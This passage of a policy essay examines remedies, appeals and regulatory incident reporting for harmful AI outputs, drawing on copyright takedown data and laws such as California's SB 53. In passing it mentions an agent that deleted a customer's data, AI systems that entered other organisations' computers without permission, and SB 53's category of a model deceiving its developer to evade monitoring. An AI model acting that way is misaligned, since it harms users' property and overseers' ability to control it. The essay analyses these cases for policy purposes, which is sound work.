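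### Models that people have already downloaded

Almost all of these remedies depend on the developer running the model on its own computers. Some developers instead publish the model's weights, the numbers learned in training that determine how it responds. Anyone with suitable hardware can then download them and run the model independently.

The developer of an open-weight model can't suspend users it doesn't know about. Filters, classifiers and system prompts are separate from the weights, so the person running the model can leave them out. Safety training and the removal of knowledge change the weights themselves, but a user can weaken both by training the model further. If the developer releases a safer version or withdraws the model, existing copies keep working. OpenAI could replace its GPT-4o update in about a day because users reached it through OpenAI's servers. If people had downloaded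 the update, OpenAI could only have asked them to delete it.

Ordinary takedown is somewhat useful again here, because a published model is a file at a web address. A site that hosts a model altered to undress people in photos can remove it, and a search engine can stop linking to it. This makes the model harder to find, but it doesn't affect copies on private computers.

The EU ban may leave a gap for open-weight models, because it applies to a general-purpose system only if people can make the images "without requiring significant technical modification". The developer of an open-weight model could argue that its model refused such requests until somebody retrained it. Whoever offers the retrained model as an undressing service would be covered, but may be anonymous or based outside Europe. *Targeted and Ignored* (Shultz, Heumann and colleagues, 2026) had urged the EU to cover the misuse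 of open-weight models explicitly.

Shultz and colleagues searched 200 websites for the names of all 720 members of the European Parliament. They found eight, all women, in manipulated sexual images still online, and another 22 on pages that linked their names or portraits to an undressing tool. They argue that most of the harm comes from small, often offshore sites, while the strongest European duties apply to the largest platforms. They want app stores, payment companies and web hosts to share responsibility, and regulators to measure prevention instead of counting takedowns. The day after the EU's ban on AI nudification began, nine of the ten most popular undressing sites were still accessible in the EU, according to NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026). One day is too short to judge a ban, but these sites are unlikely to close voluntarily.

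### Choosing the narrowest remedy that works

For the false accusation of fraud, an entry in a table like Volokh's should be enough, especially if a small classifier checks the meaning of each sentence as well as its exact words. The entry needs enough detail, such as a town or an employer, to distinguish the person from others with the same name. If the accusation comes from the instructions of a custom GPT, deleting those instructions may be enough.

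The sexualised picture needs two remedies. The site that hosts it should delete that copy, and the company behind the generator should stop the same kind of edit from working on any real person's photograph. Suspending the user who requested the picture makes sense if the records show what they asked for. If the picture came from a downloaded model, only deletion is available, and the victim may have to keep searching for new copies.

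A model that advises people to stop taking a medicine needs a quick repair followed by a slower one. The developer can change the system prompt the same day, with an exception for emergencies, and use a classifier to catch the most dangerous answers. It can then train the model on better answers and relax the classifier if tests show that the training worked. If the advice appears in a health app, the app's developer should change its own instructions immediately, since it can't retrain another company's model. If the fault appeared with last week's update, returning to the earlier version may be better than these repairs.

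The agent that deleted a customer's data needs a change in the software around the model. The developer should first restore the data from a backup, if there is one. It can then require the customer's approval before the agent deletes anything, and have the file system enforce that rule in case the model doesn't follow instructions. Honest users would have to make an extra click. An agent can also destroy a file by overwriting it, so the rule has to cover every action that the customer can't undo.

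## Counter-notices and appeals

An overly broad remedy stays in place until somebody notices it and objects. Copyright law leaves noticing and objecting mostly to uploaders, and very few send a counter-notice.

### How often uploaders object

Most of the services that Urban and colleagues interviewed considered counter-notices impractical. Only one service or copyright owner in the study received more than a handful a year. Many received none, including some large services that handled thousands of notices.

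GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, acted on 2,321 valid copyright notices in 2022 and received 36 valid counter-notices, about one for every 64 notices. It took down 25,501 projects and reinstated 114, according to GitHub's *2022 Transparency Report* (2023). The rate was similar in 2019, when TorrentFreak reported 37 counter-notices and 1,762 notices. GitHub sometimes lets programmers fix the disputed part of a project before it takes anything down, which may prevent some counter-notices.

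YouTube's figures cover two procedures. In the first, anyone can send YouTube a formal copyright notice through a public web form, and the uploader can answer with a counter-notice. In the second, software called Content ID compares uploaded videos with files supplied by approved copyright owners and automatically makes a claim when it finds a match. A claim is not a legal notice and usually leaves the video online. In 2025, copyright owners took the video's advertising income in over 90% of claims.

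| YouTube in 2025 | Content ID claims | Removals through the public web form |
|---|---:|---:|
| Total | 2,502,941,368 | About 2.7 million |
| Uploader objected | 12,840,608 | About 267,000 |
| Share | 0.51% | 9.9% |

Uploaders won 67.42% of Content ID disputes, according to TorrentFreak's *YouTube Processed 2.5 Billion Content ID Copyright Claims in 2025*. But the copyright owner reviews the dispute first, and the uploader wins if the owner withdraws the claim or doesn't answer within 30 days. The figure therefore measures how often owners gave up their claims, with no independent party deciding who was right.

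YouTube also checks counter-notices before forwarding them to copyright owners. In the second half of 2023, it forwarded 21.4% and rejected 75.8%. Some of the rejected counter-notices lacked a legally required detail, such as the uploader's address. Others gave a poor reason, such as having credited the copyright owner. If YouTube forwarded the same share in 2025, fewer than 60,000 of the 267,000 counter-notices reached copyright owners.

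### Why few objections don't mean few mistakes

Uploaders won about 8.7 million Content ID disputes in 2025, or 0.35% of all claims. If only 0.35% of claims were wrong, nearly everyone with a good case objected and won. If 5% were wrong, there were about 125 million bad claims, and uploaders overturned only 7% of them. The dispute figures are the same in both cases, so we can't use them to determine which is closer to the truth.

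A high success rate for appeals doesn't show how often the original decisions were wrong, because people with strong cases are more likely to appeal. GitHub approved 603 of the 763 appeals (79%) it received in 2022 from users whose accounts it had restricted under US trade sanctions, but this doesn't mean that 79% of all the restrictions were mistakes.

Section 512 doesn't require search engines to offer a counter-notice procedure, so the owner of a website that Google wrongly drops from its results has no legal right to one. Most of the notices in the audits of mistaken requests went to Google Search.

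### Why people stay silent

*Using experimental evidence to improve delegated enforcement* (Fiala and Husovec, 2022) suggests four reasons why uploaders rarely complain. The item may be worth less than the trouble of complaining, or uploaders may assume that the other side knows the law better. They may expect the service to ignore them, or fear that it will retaliate. Other possible reasons are that nobody told them about the removal, that they fear a lawsuit or having to reveal their address, or that they know the notice was right.

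Some uploaders don't object because they don't know their material was removed. Fiala and Husovec describe a 2004 test in which a researcher named Nas posted an 1871 work by a famous Dutch author, then sent complaints from an invented copyright owner. Seven of ten Dutch providers removed or blocked the page, sometimes without telling the site's operator. But GitHub and YouTube do tell uploaders, and most still don't object.

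Fear of a lawsuit probably matters more. One service told Urban and colleagues that counter-notices were nearly always irrelevant because the language of a typical notice leaves users "too afraid". Several services hesitated to encourage users to contest even clearly invalid notices, because a user might then face a media company's lawyers.

Lawsuits are rare. In 2025, 10,698 Content ID claims reached the point where the copyright owner had to sue to keep the video down, and fewer than 1% led to a lawsuit. GitHub heard of no such lawsuits in 2022. But if an uploader had a 0.5% chance of paying the maximum award of $150,000, objecting would cost $750 on average, far more than most home videos earn.

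Uploaders' behaviour in the later stages of Content ID disputes is consistent with fear, but doesn't prove it. In the second half of 2023, copyright owners rejected 1.4 million disputes, and uploaders appealed only 6% of those rejections. Uploaders whose appeals fail can cancel the appeal or delete the video to avoid a copyright strike, which counts towards losing their account. They did so in about 84% of failed appeals. Probably some of these uploaders were afraid and others realised they were wrong.

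Revealing an address in a counter-notice can be dangerous. One service described allegedly abusive ex-husbands who sent copyright notices about their former wives' pictures to find out where the women lived. It suggested a proxy service that would let users contest a notice, and accept legal responsibility if they lost, without revealing their identity to the complainant.

YouTube's figures for different reporting tools help separate these explanations. In the second half of 2023, uploaders sent counter-notices against 7.5% of removals made through the public web form, but against less than 2% of those made through two tools with restricted access. A counter-notice carries the same legal risk and reveals the same address whichever tool was used, so these deterrents alone can't explain the difference. Bad notices probably explain part of it, because YouTube judged about 6% of requests through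 the public form to be abusive, compared with less than 1% for either of the other tools. So some uploaders do stay silent because the notice was right. But uploaders may also challenge fewer removals made through the restricted tools because they are more afraid of a film studio than of a rival YouTuber.

Uploaders are also more likely to object when they have more to lose. They object much more often to removals than to Content ID claims, even though a counter-notice is riskier than a dispute. A claim may cost an uploader only the advertising income from a video that earns almost nothing, while a removal takes down the video.

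The two-week wait can also make an objection pointless. YouTube removed several of John McCain's campaign advertisements in October 2008, weeks before the US presidential election.

### An experiment with an outside judge

Fiala and Husovec tested whether people would complain more if they had a realistic chance of winning. They had 148 students at Tilburg University in the Netherlands play a game based on notice and takedown. One player acted as the service and the other as the creator of the material, although the instructions called them only A and B.

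In each round, the service had 15 seconds to decide whether a maze had a solution. Answering "yes" meant taking the material down, and "no" meant keeping it up. Half the mazes had a solution. The creator had 30 seconds to study the same maze, because creators usually know more about their own material.

Both players started each round with 10 tokens, which they could later exchange for money. A takedown, even a wrong one, cost the creator 4 tokens and the service nothing. After every five rounds, the service risked losing everything it had earned in them, and the chance of this rose by 10 percentage points for each time it had wrongly kept material up.

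The creator could pay 2 tokens to send a counter-notice, but it had only a 25% chance of reaching the service. A counter-notice that arrived cost the service 1 token unless the service changed its decision. Even if the service always did so, the creator would recover only 1 token on average (25% of 4), for a net loss of 1 token.

All the students played 15 rounds under these rules. About half then played another 15 rounds with an outside dispute body, which the researchers programmed always to decide correctly. A creator whose counter-notice had failed could pay this body 5 tokens to review the decision. If the creator won, the service had to reverse the takedown and pay compensation and fees. The creator then received 8 tokens and recovered the 4 lost to the takedown.

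A creator who accepted a takedown finished the round with 6 tokens. One who fought it to the end finished with 11 tokens after winning, or a net loss of 1 after losing. Compared with accepting, fighting gained 5 tokens or lost 7, so it was worthwhile only for a creator who was at least 58% sure of being right. The fee discouraged weak complaints but still left strong ones worth pursuing.

| Last 15 rounds | Without the outside body | With it |
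|---|---:|---:|
| Wrong takedowns, as a share of first decisions | 30% | 19% |
| Material wrongly kept up, as a share of first decisions | 12% | 18% |
| Takedowns that the creator contested | 12% | 44% |
| Final outcomes that were correct | 58% | 75% |
| Service's average earnings per round | 9.44 | 8.22 |
| Creator's average earnings per round | 7.24 | 8.19 |

Without the outside body, experience made both players behave worse. Services' error rate rose from 28% in the first 15 rounds to 42% in the last 15, and most of the errors were takedowns. Creators contested 20% of takedowns at first but only 12% later, because they had learned that objecting did not work.

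Creators appealed to the outside body in 90 of the 97 cases where they could, and won 58. Most of the improvement came from these rulings. Services' first decisions were not significantly more accurate overall, but they were on easy mazes, where accuracy was 74% with the outside body and 61% without it. On hard mazes the outside body made almost no difference to first decisions; having to pay for mistakes helps only if the service can tell which decisions are mistakes.

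The experiment leaves out the person who sent the notice. Services wrongly kept more material up when the outside body existed, although the increase was not quite statistically significant. A creator has little reason to appeal a decision in their favour, so the outside body rarely corrected these mistakes. In real disputes, the outside body would also make some mistakes.

### Europe's out-of-court bodies

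The DSA includes a similar arrangement. Under Article 20, users of all but small online platforms can complain to the platform about a decision free of charge, and so can people whose notices it rejected. Article 21 lets both groups take the dispute to a certified outside body. If the user wins, the platform pays the body's fees and the user's reasonable costs. Unlike the service in the experiment, though, the platform does not have to follow the ruling.

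Appeals Centre Europe, one of these bodies, handles disputes about Facebook, Instagram, TikTok and YouTube. It ruled against the platform in more than three-quarters of its decisions between November 2024 and August 2025, according to Tech Buzz Ireland's *Appeals Centre Europe's First Transparency Report Shines Light on Social Media Mistakes*. Many of these rulings are weak evidence of whether the platform was right, because the centre rules for the user by default if the platform doesn't send it the material.

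Where Appeals Centre Europe saw the material, it overturned about two-thirds of decisions on restricted goods and services and more than half of those on adult nudity. One platform had used its nudity rules to remove a post showing someone checking themselves for cancer. These rates cover only disputes that people took to an outside body, so they are probably higher than the error rate for all removals.

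Missing material remains a problem. Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* (2026), which covers April 2025 to March 2026, says that the share of cases in which platforms supplied the material had stopped rising. In most cases about suspended accounts, platforms were "unable or unwilling" to provide it. An outside appeals body for AI would depend even more on the developer's cooperation, because the developer may hold the only record of what its filter blocked.

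### A blocked answer has no one to defend it

The creators in the experiment complained because they knew they had lost 4 tokens. A patient whose chatbot leaves out accurate advice about tapering off a medicine may not realise that anything is missing. The model wrote the advice, so there is no human author to object either.

There are exceptions. Someone who publishes a custom GPT resembles an uploader and will probably notice if OpenAI removes it. A person whose name a chatbot refuses to write may object, as Jonathan Turley did, but only if they find out about the block.

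The developer could itself defend the answer. Fiala and Husovec point out that Google disputes many requests under the right to be forgotten, perhaps because people want complete search results, though even then the websites concerned supply vital information. AI developers also want their products to be useful, but this gives them much more reason to fix a block that annoys millions of users than one that affects a single name or a rare disease.

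In the earlier example, a classifier that screened advice about a medicine kept a good answer from 980 patients a month. If the chatbot told them this had happened, and they objected as often as uploaders dispute Content ID claims, the developer would receive about five objections a month. The developer would probably receive none if the patients weren't told.

An average of five objections a month could still be enough, because one correction to a model's filter helps everyone who asks the same question. The chance of at least one objection in a given month would be about 99%, but it would fall to about 10% if the block affected only 20 patients a month. Rare questions would therefore need some other protection even if every user knew about every block.

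### Who could object instead

The easiest improvement is to tell users when a filter has removed something and give them a button to object. Users noticed ChatGPT's block on "David Mayer" because the chatbot visibly stopped, but they might have taken much longer to notice if it had quietly left out the name. The message has to be vague in some cases, because "we removed a claim that this person committed fraud" would repeat the accusation. It could say that the developer restricted information about the person after a complaint.

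Random audits can find mistaken blocks that users don't notice. An independent reviewer could judge how many answers in a random sample of blocked ones should have reached the user. The classifier in the medicine example blocked 1,800 dangerous answers and 980 good ones, so 35% of its blocks were mistakes. A sample of 400 blocked answers would usually give an estimate between about 31% and 40%. At 15 minutes per answer, the review would take 100 hours.

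A sample of all blocked answers would probably miss rare blocks. If one name accounted for one in 10,000 blocked answers, a sample of 400 would have a 96% chance of missing it. The reviewer should therefore also check entries in the filter's table directly, including those that rarely block an answer. The developer would have to keep some blocked answers for this purpose, with users' personal details removed.

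Blocks could also expire automatically. ChatGPT's name filter was still blocking Turley's name about two years after OpenAI introduced it. Under an expiry rule, the block would have ended unless OpenAI renewed it every six months or whenever it released a new model. To stop developers from renewing every block without checking whether it was still needed, the rule could require a new test. If the model no longer made the false accusation in 300 trials with the filter off, the developer could remove the entry and keep monitoring the model's answers.

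Letting blocks expire is risky where one failure does serious harm. A block on sexualised pictures of real people should not end because somebody forgot to renew it. If a block covers a false accusation, the developer should do the retesting itself so that the victim doesn't have to complain every six months.

Some disputes over blocks are about whether the information should be available, which a test can't settle. A public advocate could argue these cases for future users, with the power to see the list of blocks and take disputed ones to an outside body. Fiala and Husovec suggest that users could refer cases to charities at low cost, and that a charity or government could pay the fees. GitHub already has a million-dollar fund to defend programmers against some copyright claims, according to TorrentFreak's *GitHub Reports DMCA Takedown Record and Surging Anti-Circumvention Claims*. If the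 developer had to pay whenever the advocate won, it would have a reason to check blocks before imposing them. But an advocate could examine only a small share of a classifier's decisions, and would need to be independent of the developer even if the developer funded the work.

Researchers could find some of the blocks that an advocate misses. The names that stopped ChatGPT worked through OpenAI's API, so outsiders could compare the two and see that a filter was probably responsible. A developer can ignore a researcher who reports such a block, because the researcher has lost nothing. Legal standing would let the researcher demand a reasoned decision and appeal it on behalf of the affected users. The outside body would still have to judge the evidence in each case, because researchers will tend to pursue blocks that make an interesting paper, and a company could pay a researcher to challenge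 a block that protects a victim.

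## What happens when reports go to a regulator

When a patient flags dangerous medical advice from a chatbot, a regulator can compare the flag with other people's reports about the same chatbot, and it may be able to make the developer respond. The developer has little reason to do either on its own. Several laws now let the public report AI harms to an authority, but the newest American ones mostly concern disasters.

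### California's reporting portal

California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. It requires the state's Office of Emergency Services to accept reports of "critical safety incidents" from AI developers and from the public. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) counts four kinds of event:

- someone steals, changes or gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, and this leads to death or bodily injury;
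- a "catastrophic risk" comes true and does harm;
- loss of control of a frontier model causes death or bodily injury;
- a frontier model uses deception to get around its developer's controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

A risk counts as catastrophic only if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must also involve the model giving expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user.

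These definitions exclude almost everything an ordinary user would flag. The false accusation of fraud and the sexualised picture fall far outside them. The medicine advice probably wouldn't qualify even if a patient died, because nobody had lost control of the model. The agent that deleted a customer's data arguably evaded its user's control, but since nobody was hurt, the deletion would count only if it destroyed more than a billion dollars' worth of property.

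Some much more serious failures fell outside the law too. In 2026 the public learned that AI systems from several leading developers had got into other organisations' computers without permission. Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, reported that SB 53 did not cover those incidents. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) identifies seven basic choices in setting up such a system, including whether harm must already have happened. California mostly requires harm, so its office will not hear about many near misses, which often give warning with the least harm.

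Members of the public who witness a qualifying incident have to explain why it qualifies and state whether it involved the company's internal use of the model. They will struggle to do either. For example, the law covers only models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, and companies rarely publish how many they used.

The office must review reports from developers, but it can choose whether to review reports from the public. Members of the public who report an incident have no right to a reply. A large developer that doesn't report an incident within 15 days of discovering it faces a penalty of up to $1 million.

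Nobody outside the state government can yet tell how many people have used the system. The portal's public page, Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*, gives no count. From 1 January 2027 the office must produce an annual summary, but only of incidents it has reviewed, so a public report it never reviewed may not be counted. The office will also anonymise the summary, so readers won't learn which models were involved (CalMatters, 2025). Journalists can't obtain the reports through a public-records request either.

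The legislature justified secrecy on the grounds that a report might contain information that threatens public safety or hampers the response. That is a good reason to withhold how a model helped somebody build a weapon, but a much weaker reason to withhold how many reports concerned each company.

California may widen the system. In *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), the governor's office announced recommendations to expand incident reporting and let the state order the immediate shutdown of a dangerous model. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on carrying out SB 53, treats California's handling of incident reports as undecided.

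The choice of agency also matters. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) argues that an authority needs secure storage, staff who understand the reports, the power and resources to respond, and independence. It also suggests that different agencies might handle different subjects. An emergency office with a cybersecurity centre is a sensible place to report a stolen model, but not bad advice about blood-pressure tablets.

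### New York, Illinois, Europe and the FTC

New York's RAISE Act follows California's arrangement. The New York State Senate's *Section 1422* (2026) lets developers and the public submit reports, with the same details as in California. According to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), the Act creates a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services. The Act doesn't take effect until 1 January 2027, so there are no reports to count yet.

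Illinois also passed a law in 2026 that lets the public report critical safety incidents, as Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* explains. Developers there will have 72 hours to report, as in New York, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026).

The EU's AI Act separates companies' reports from the public's complaints. Article 73 requires the provider of a "high-risk" system to report serious incidents to a national authority, normally within 15 days. A single death counts as a serious incident, a far lower threshold than California's. But the 2026 amendments postponed the rules for most high-risk systems until December 2027, so Article 73 will apply to few systems before then.

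Many everyday systems will stay outside Article 73 even after that date. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) classes an agent that screens job applicants as high-risk. A customer-service agent usually isn't high-risk unless it feeds into decisions such as who gets credit. So the company whose agent deleted a customer's data would probably have nothing to report under the article.

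Developers of the most capable general-purpose models have a separate duty to report serious incidents. Those that signed the EU's code of practice promised to report them within 2 to 15 days, depending on severity. They must send updates every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the problem, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025).

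Article 85 of the AI Act lets anyone complain to a national market surveillance authority if they have grounds to think a company has broken the Act. The authority has to take complaints into account, but the complainant has no right to a decision. A complaint could be useful against an image generator now that the ban on sexualised images of real people applies. A patient complaining about the medicine advice would first have to work out which rule the company had broken.

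The FTC's website for reporting ignored removal requests suits the person in the sexualised picture better, because the only issue there is whether a platform failed to act under the TAKE IT DOWN Act. Neither that Act nor Articles 73 and 85 require the authorities to publish how many reports they receive.

### Companies that report too much

US federal law already requires online services to report any apparent child sexual abuse material they learn of to the CyberTipline. The National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, a non-profit, runs this central tipline and passes reports to the police. The tipline received 36.2 million reports in 2023 and 20.5 million in 2024. The number fell partly because a new feature let companies combine related reports.

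A service can be fined hundreds of thousands of dollars for knowingly failing to report, but it faces little risk for reporting something harmless. The law also largely lets companies decide which details to include. Companies therefore have an incentive to report everything doubtful and spend little time on each report. In 2022 the centre judged that only about half of companies' reports contained enough information for investigators to act on.

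AI has made the totals even harder to interpret. Reports involving generative AI rose from 4,700 in 2023 to 67,000 in 2024, and passed one million in 2025. Most of the 2025 reports came from Amazon, which had found suspected abuse images while screening its AI training data. Amazon had set its scanner to catch doubtful files, which produced many false alarms, and it didn't disclose where the files came from. Police could do very little with those reports, and the total is a poor guide to how often people use AI to make such images.

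A broad duty to report other AI harms would create the same temptation to over-report. If a developer faced a $1 million penalty for each missed incident and no penalty for a useless report, its lawyers might want to forward every conversation in which someone mentions stopping a medication. SB 53 mostly avoids this problem because it covers so few incidents. A voluntary system has the opposite problem of too few reports. CalMatters cites a Stanford group that studied 13 AI companies and found that only three regularly reported incidents.

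### Complaints written from a template

The public can flood a regulator with reports too. The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) takes complaints about banks, lenders and credit bureaus. It received about 3.2 million in 2024, and more than four in five concerned credit reports. The credit bureaus blame the volume on firms that promise to repair people's credit records and send the same letter for many customers.

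A templated complaint may still be true, since many people with a real error in their credit record don't know how to describe it and a template helps them. But a regulator that only counts letters will mostly measure how many the letter-writing firms send. With AI flags, it could instead count distinct conversations that the developer confirms took place.

The CFPB forwards each complaint to the company, which has to respond, as Dai and colleagues explain. The bureau doesn't decide who is right, though a required response is more than most people who flag a chatbot can expect. But the procedure focuses on settling individual complaints, and Dai and colleagues knew of no enforcement action or law that had come from insights in the complaint database. That assessment may be too harsh, since the bureau says that complaints inform its supervision of companies. Outside researchers who analysed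 the complaints together found troubling trends, which suggests that anyone who looked could have found them.

### How weak reports can reveal a real danger

Two US health agencies, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) and the Food and Drug Administration, look for such trends in the Vaccine Adverse Event Reporting System (VAERS). Anyone can report an illness that followed a vaccination, whether or not the vaccine caused it. A doctor once reported that a flu vaccine had turned him into the Incredible Hulk, and the system accepted the report.

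Even so, VAERS has exposed real dangers. In July 1999, after 15 reports of a rare bowel obstruction in babies, the CDC suspended its recommendation of a new rotavirus vaccine. The manufacturer withdrew the vaccine that October.

Doctors first noticed heart inflammation after COVID-19 vaccination in individual patients, and thought it might be common in all groups. Later analysis of VAERS reports helped show that the extra risk was concentrated in younger men. Dai and colleagues argue that the agencies could have confirmed this sooner if they had sorted the reports by age and sex as they came in.

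VAERS also publishes its reports, and opponents of vaccination have presented the deaths listed there as caused by vaccines. This mistake is easy to make because some people die soon after a vaccination by coincidence. If 6% of a million elderly people die in an ordinary year, about 4,900 of them will die in the 30 days after any injection, even one of salt water.

A public list of suicides among chatbot users would invite the same mistake. If a chatbot has 100 million users, some will kill themselves no matter what it tells them. The number of deaths can't show whether the chatbot made any of them more likely, although the conversations might.

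### Acting on a pattern

VAERS is a working example of what Dai and colleagues call *aggregated individual reporting*, which they propose for AI. An administrator collects reports about one system over time, and a pattern in them triggers action that no single report would. They know of no public system of this kind in mainstream use for AI. Existing AI incident databases mostly collect news stories about many different systems, so it is hard to learn much about any one of them.

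A small example shows why pooling works even when most reports are unreliable. Suppose the old version of a chatbot had two million conversations about a certain medicine, and 40 users reported that it had wrongly told them to stop taking it. The new version has 500,000 such conversations in its first week. If nothing has changed, the regulator should expect:

500,000 × 40 ÷ 2,000,000 = 10 reports

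The regulator receives 24 reports when the expected number is 10. If people report independently, the chance of getting 24 or more is about 1 in 8,300 under the Poisson distribution, the standard formula for counts of rare events. Many of the 24 may be mistaken, as most single flags probably are. But mistaken flags ought to arrive at about the same rate for both versions, so they can't easily explain the increase. The regulator has a good reason to ask the developer for the conversations and to test the new version.

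The regulator would need to be strict about what counts as a jump in reports, because it would be monitoring many medicines and chatbots at once. If it checked 1,000 combinations every week and investigated every result with a less than 1% probability of arising by chance, it could have up to ten false alarms a week. With a cut-off of 1 in 8,300, it would have about one every eight weeks.

The calculation also depends on people being as willing to report as they were before, which a newspaper story about dangerous chatbots could change in a day.

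| Effect of the story on reporting | Expected reports | Chance of 24 or more |
|---|---:|---:|
| None | 10 | 1 in 8,300 |
| Up by half | 15 | 2% |
| Doubled | 20 | 21% |

If reporting doubled, 24 reports would be unremarkable. The regulator can partly correct for this by comparing shares of reports, as drug regulators do. Suppose this medicine accounted for 40 of 2,000 reports of bad medical advice from the old version (2%) and 24 of 600 from the new one (4%). A general rise in reporting should leave the share roughly unchanged, so the doubled share still looks suspicious. But if the story was about this medicine in particular, it would also raise the share, and the regulator would have to rely on testing.

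The signal in this example is 14 extra reports, which one determined person could write in an afternoon. Dai and colleagues recognise this danger and compare it to "review bombing", in which crowds post hostile reviews of a product. A pattern of reports should therefore start an investigation, but shouldn't by itself lead to a penalty or a block.

Underreporting is harder to deal with, since some groups report much less than others. If elderly patients rarely report anything, a fault that mainly affects them may never stand out. Dai and colleagues describe statistical methods that adjust for different reporting rates, but these rely on assumptions about how much those rates differ. The administrator could also investigate a sample of cases directly to find out who isn't reporting.

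### Who should collect the reports

A developer is in the best position to analyse reports about its own model, because it knows how many conversations took place and when it changed the model. It can also fix any faults it finds. But it can ignore the results or keep them to itself.

A business customer has less information but more reason to look for problems. Dai and colleagues give the example of a hospital system that collects doctors' corrections to appointment notes written by an AI tool. The hospital might find from these corrections that the tool tends to make mistakes when a patient has to take a medicine on a schedule. It could warn its doctors the same day and press the company to fix the tool.

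Outside groups have had mixed results. In 2020 and 2021, the non-profit Mozilla used a browser extension to collect reports from YouTube users about videos they regretted watching. It found that YouTube's recommendations were responsible for a disproportionate share, and that people who didn't speak English were affected most. YouTube responded publicly but never disclosed whether the study led it to change anything. FairFare, which pools data on drivers' pay from ride-hailing apps, had more success and contributed to new legislation. Many such projects depend on grants, though, and some shut down when the funding ends.

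Public complaints that nobody collects systematically work even less reliably. Dai and colleagues suspect that the complaints about GPT-4o's sycophancy succeeded partly because likes and reposts on Twitter gave a rough count of the people affected. Around the same time, people on Reddit described relatives who had developed spiritual delusions while talking to ChatGPT. Those accounts led to magazine articles but no comparable response from OpenAI. The form of the complaints may have made a difference, but the delusions were also a much harder problem, which OpenAI could not have solved by returning to the previous model.

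A regulator has steadier funding than a charity and could have the power to demand answers. Gailmard and colleagues (2025) examine how to build an adverse-event system for AI, drawing on older systems in fields such as public health and transport. Their paper's title distinguishes "known unknowns" from "unknown unknowns", a useful way to divide the work. A regulator can order tests for harms it already suspects, but it needs open reporting to learn of harms nobody thought to test for.

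To calculate an expected rate, the regulator would also need the developer to supply the number of conversations, which SB 53 doesn't require. California could receive 24 reports about a chatbot and not know whether that was more than usual.

### What the authority should publish

The DSA Transparency Database is the most ambitious attempt to make moderation open. Online platforms, except small ones, must send the European Commission a copy of each statement they give users explaining a restriction, with personal data removed, and the Commission publishes it. The eight largest social networks submitted about 353 million of these statements in the database's first 100 days, in late 2023.

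Anyone can use the database to compare how often platforms rely on automated decisions or which rules they cite. But the entries don't include the post, so researchers can't check whether a decision was right. The database also contains only restrictions, so a platform that ignores a valid notice has nothing to submit. A regulator that copied this model for AI would learn almost nothing about unanswered flags, such as the one on medical advice, though it would learn a lot about over-compliance.

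Copying it entry by entry would also produce many records of little use. A single filter that blocks 2,780 answers a month would create 2,780 nearly identical records. One record of the filter, with the reason for it, the number of answers it blocked and the results of the latest audit, would be shorter and much more informative.

Reports of dangerous faults need more care, because publishing the details of an unrepaired one could help someone exploit it. Kolt and colleagues propose that only developers who report risks and safeguards to the government should receive the same kind of information from other developers. This would spread warnings among companies whose models may share a fault and give them a reason to take part, but it wouldn't help the public much.

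For most of what ordinary people flag, an authority could safely publish the number of reports about each model, the number it would have expected, and what it found when it investigated. Publishing all three would make it harder to repeat the VAERS mistake, though some people would still quote only the number of reports. It would also help a hospital choosing between two chatbots to judge which gives dangerous advice more often, which it won't be able to do from California's anonymised summary.

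## A flagging system built from the parts that hold up

If authorities published those figures, outsiders could check whether AI flagging was failing in the same ways as takedown. One of takedown's six main failures is the neglect of valid notices, and there is new evidence on it. HateAid, a German organisation that supports victims of online abuse, reported 301 posts to five large platforms between April 2024 and July 2025. Its lawyers had judged each post very likely illegal. According to HateAid's *Rights without reach* (2025), the platforms removed only 57%, even after complaints and appeals. HateAid chose the posts itself, so the 57% isn't an estimate for all valid notices.

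| Predicted failure | Takedown evidence | Effect of AI | Confidence | What would refute the prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overload | Google Search received 62 requests in 2008 and processed over five billion links in 2025 | Worse, because software can write flags cheaply | High if flags have legal force, low if they don't | After two years of a binding system open to everyone, staff can still read every flag |
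| Mistaken flags | 4.2% of automated requests had the wrong target, and 28.4% were questionable | Worse, because most outputs that users see are harmless | High | Reviewers confirm more than half of a random sample of the public's flags |
| Strategic flags | Two men allegedly sent false notices against 117,000 web addresses to hide competitors | Better if developers test each claim, worse if they don't | Medium | A year of audits finds almost no deceptive flags about people, companies or politics |
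| Over-blocking | Most services in one study removed material when they were unsure | Worse, because one block affects everyone who asks | High for named people, medium for other subjects | Refusals of harmless questions don't rise after developers act on flags |
| Neglect of valid flags | Platforms left up 43% of the posts that HateAid reported | Worse, because repairing a model costs more than deleting a post | High where the output breaks no law | Auditors find that developers repaired nine in ten confirmed serious faults on time |
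| No appeal | GitHub received about one counter-notice for every 64 notices | Worse, because a blocked answer has no author to defend it | High if users don't know about blocks | Users' objections overturn most of the wrong blocks that auditors find |

The last prediction depends on how easy it is to object. European users contested 165 million decisions in two years under the DSA's free complaint procedures, and platforms reversed 30% of them, according to Commission figures reported by Agence Europe. Those users generally knew that a platform had restricted them, but a patient who gets an incomplete answer may not know that anything was left out.

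### The design

A better system could combine six rules:

1. Anyone may report an output. A report leads to a check, and never to a block by itself.
2. A company must remove an item within 48 hours if the harm is plain from the item itself.
3. Software groups all other reports by problem. Staff rank the groups by severity and try to reproduce each problem.
4. Reporters with a record of accurate flags go first, and the company suspends people who repeatedly send baseless ones.
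5. An independent body checks a random sample of the company's decisions.
6. A coordinator tells every affected developer about a shared flaw before anyone publishes the details.

Checking each flag before blocking an output protects against both honest mistakes and fraud. If only 2% of the public's flags are correct, as in the earlier invented example, a company that blocked every flagged output would be wrong 49 times out of 50.

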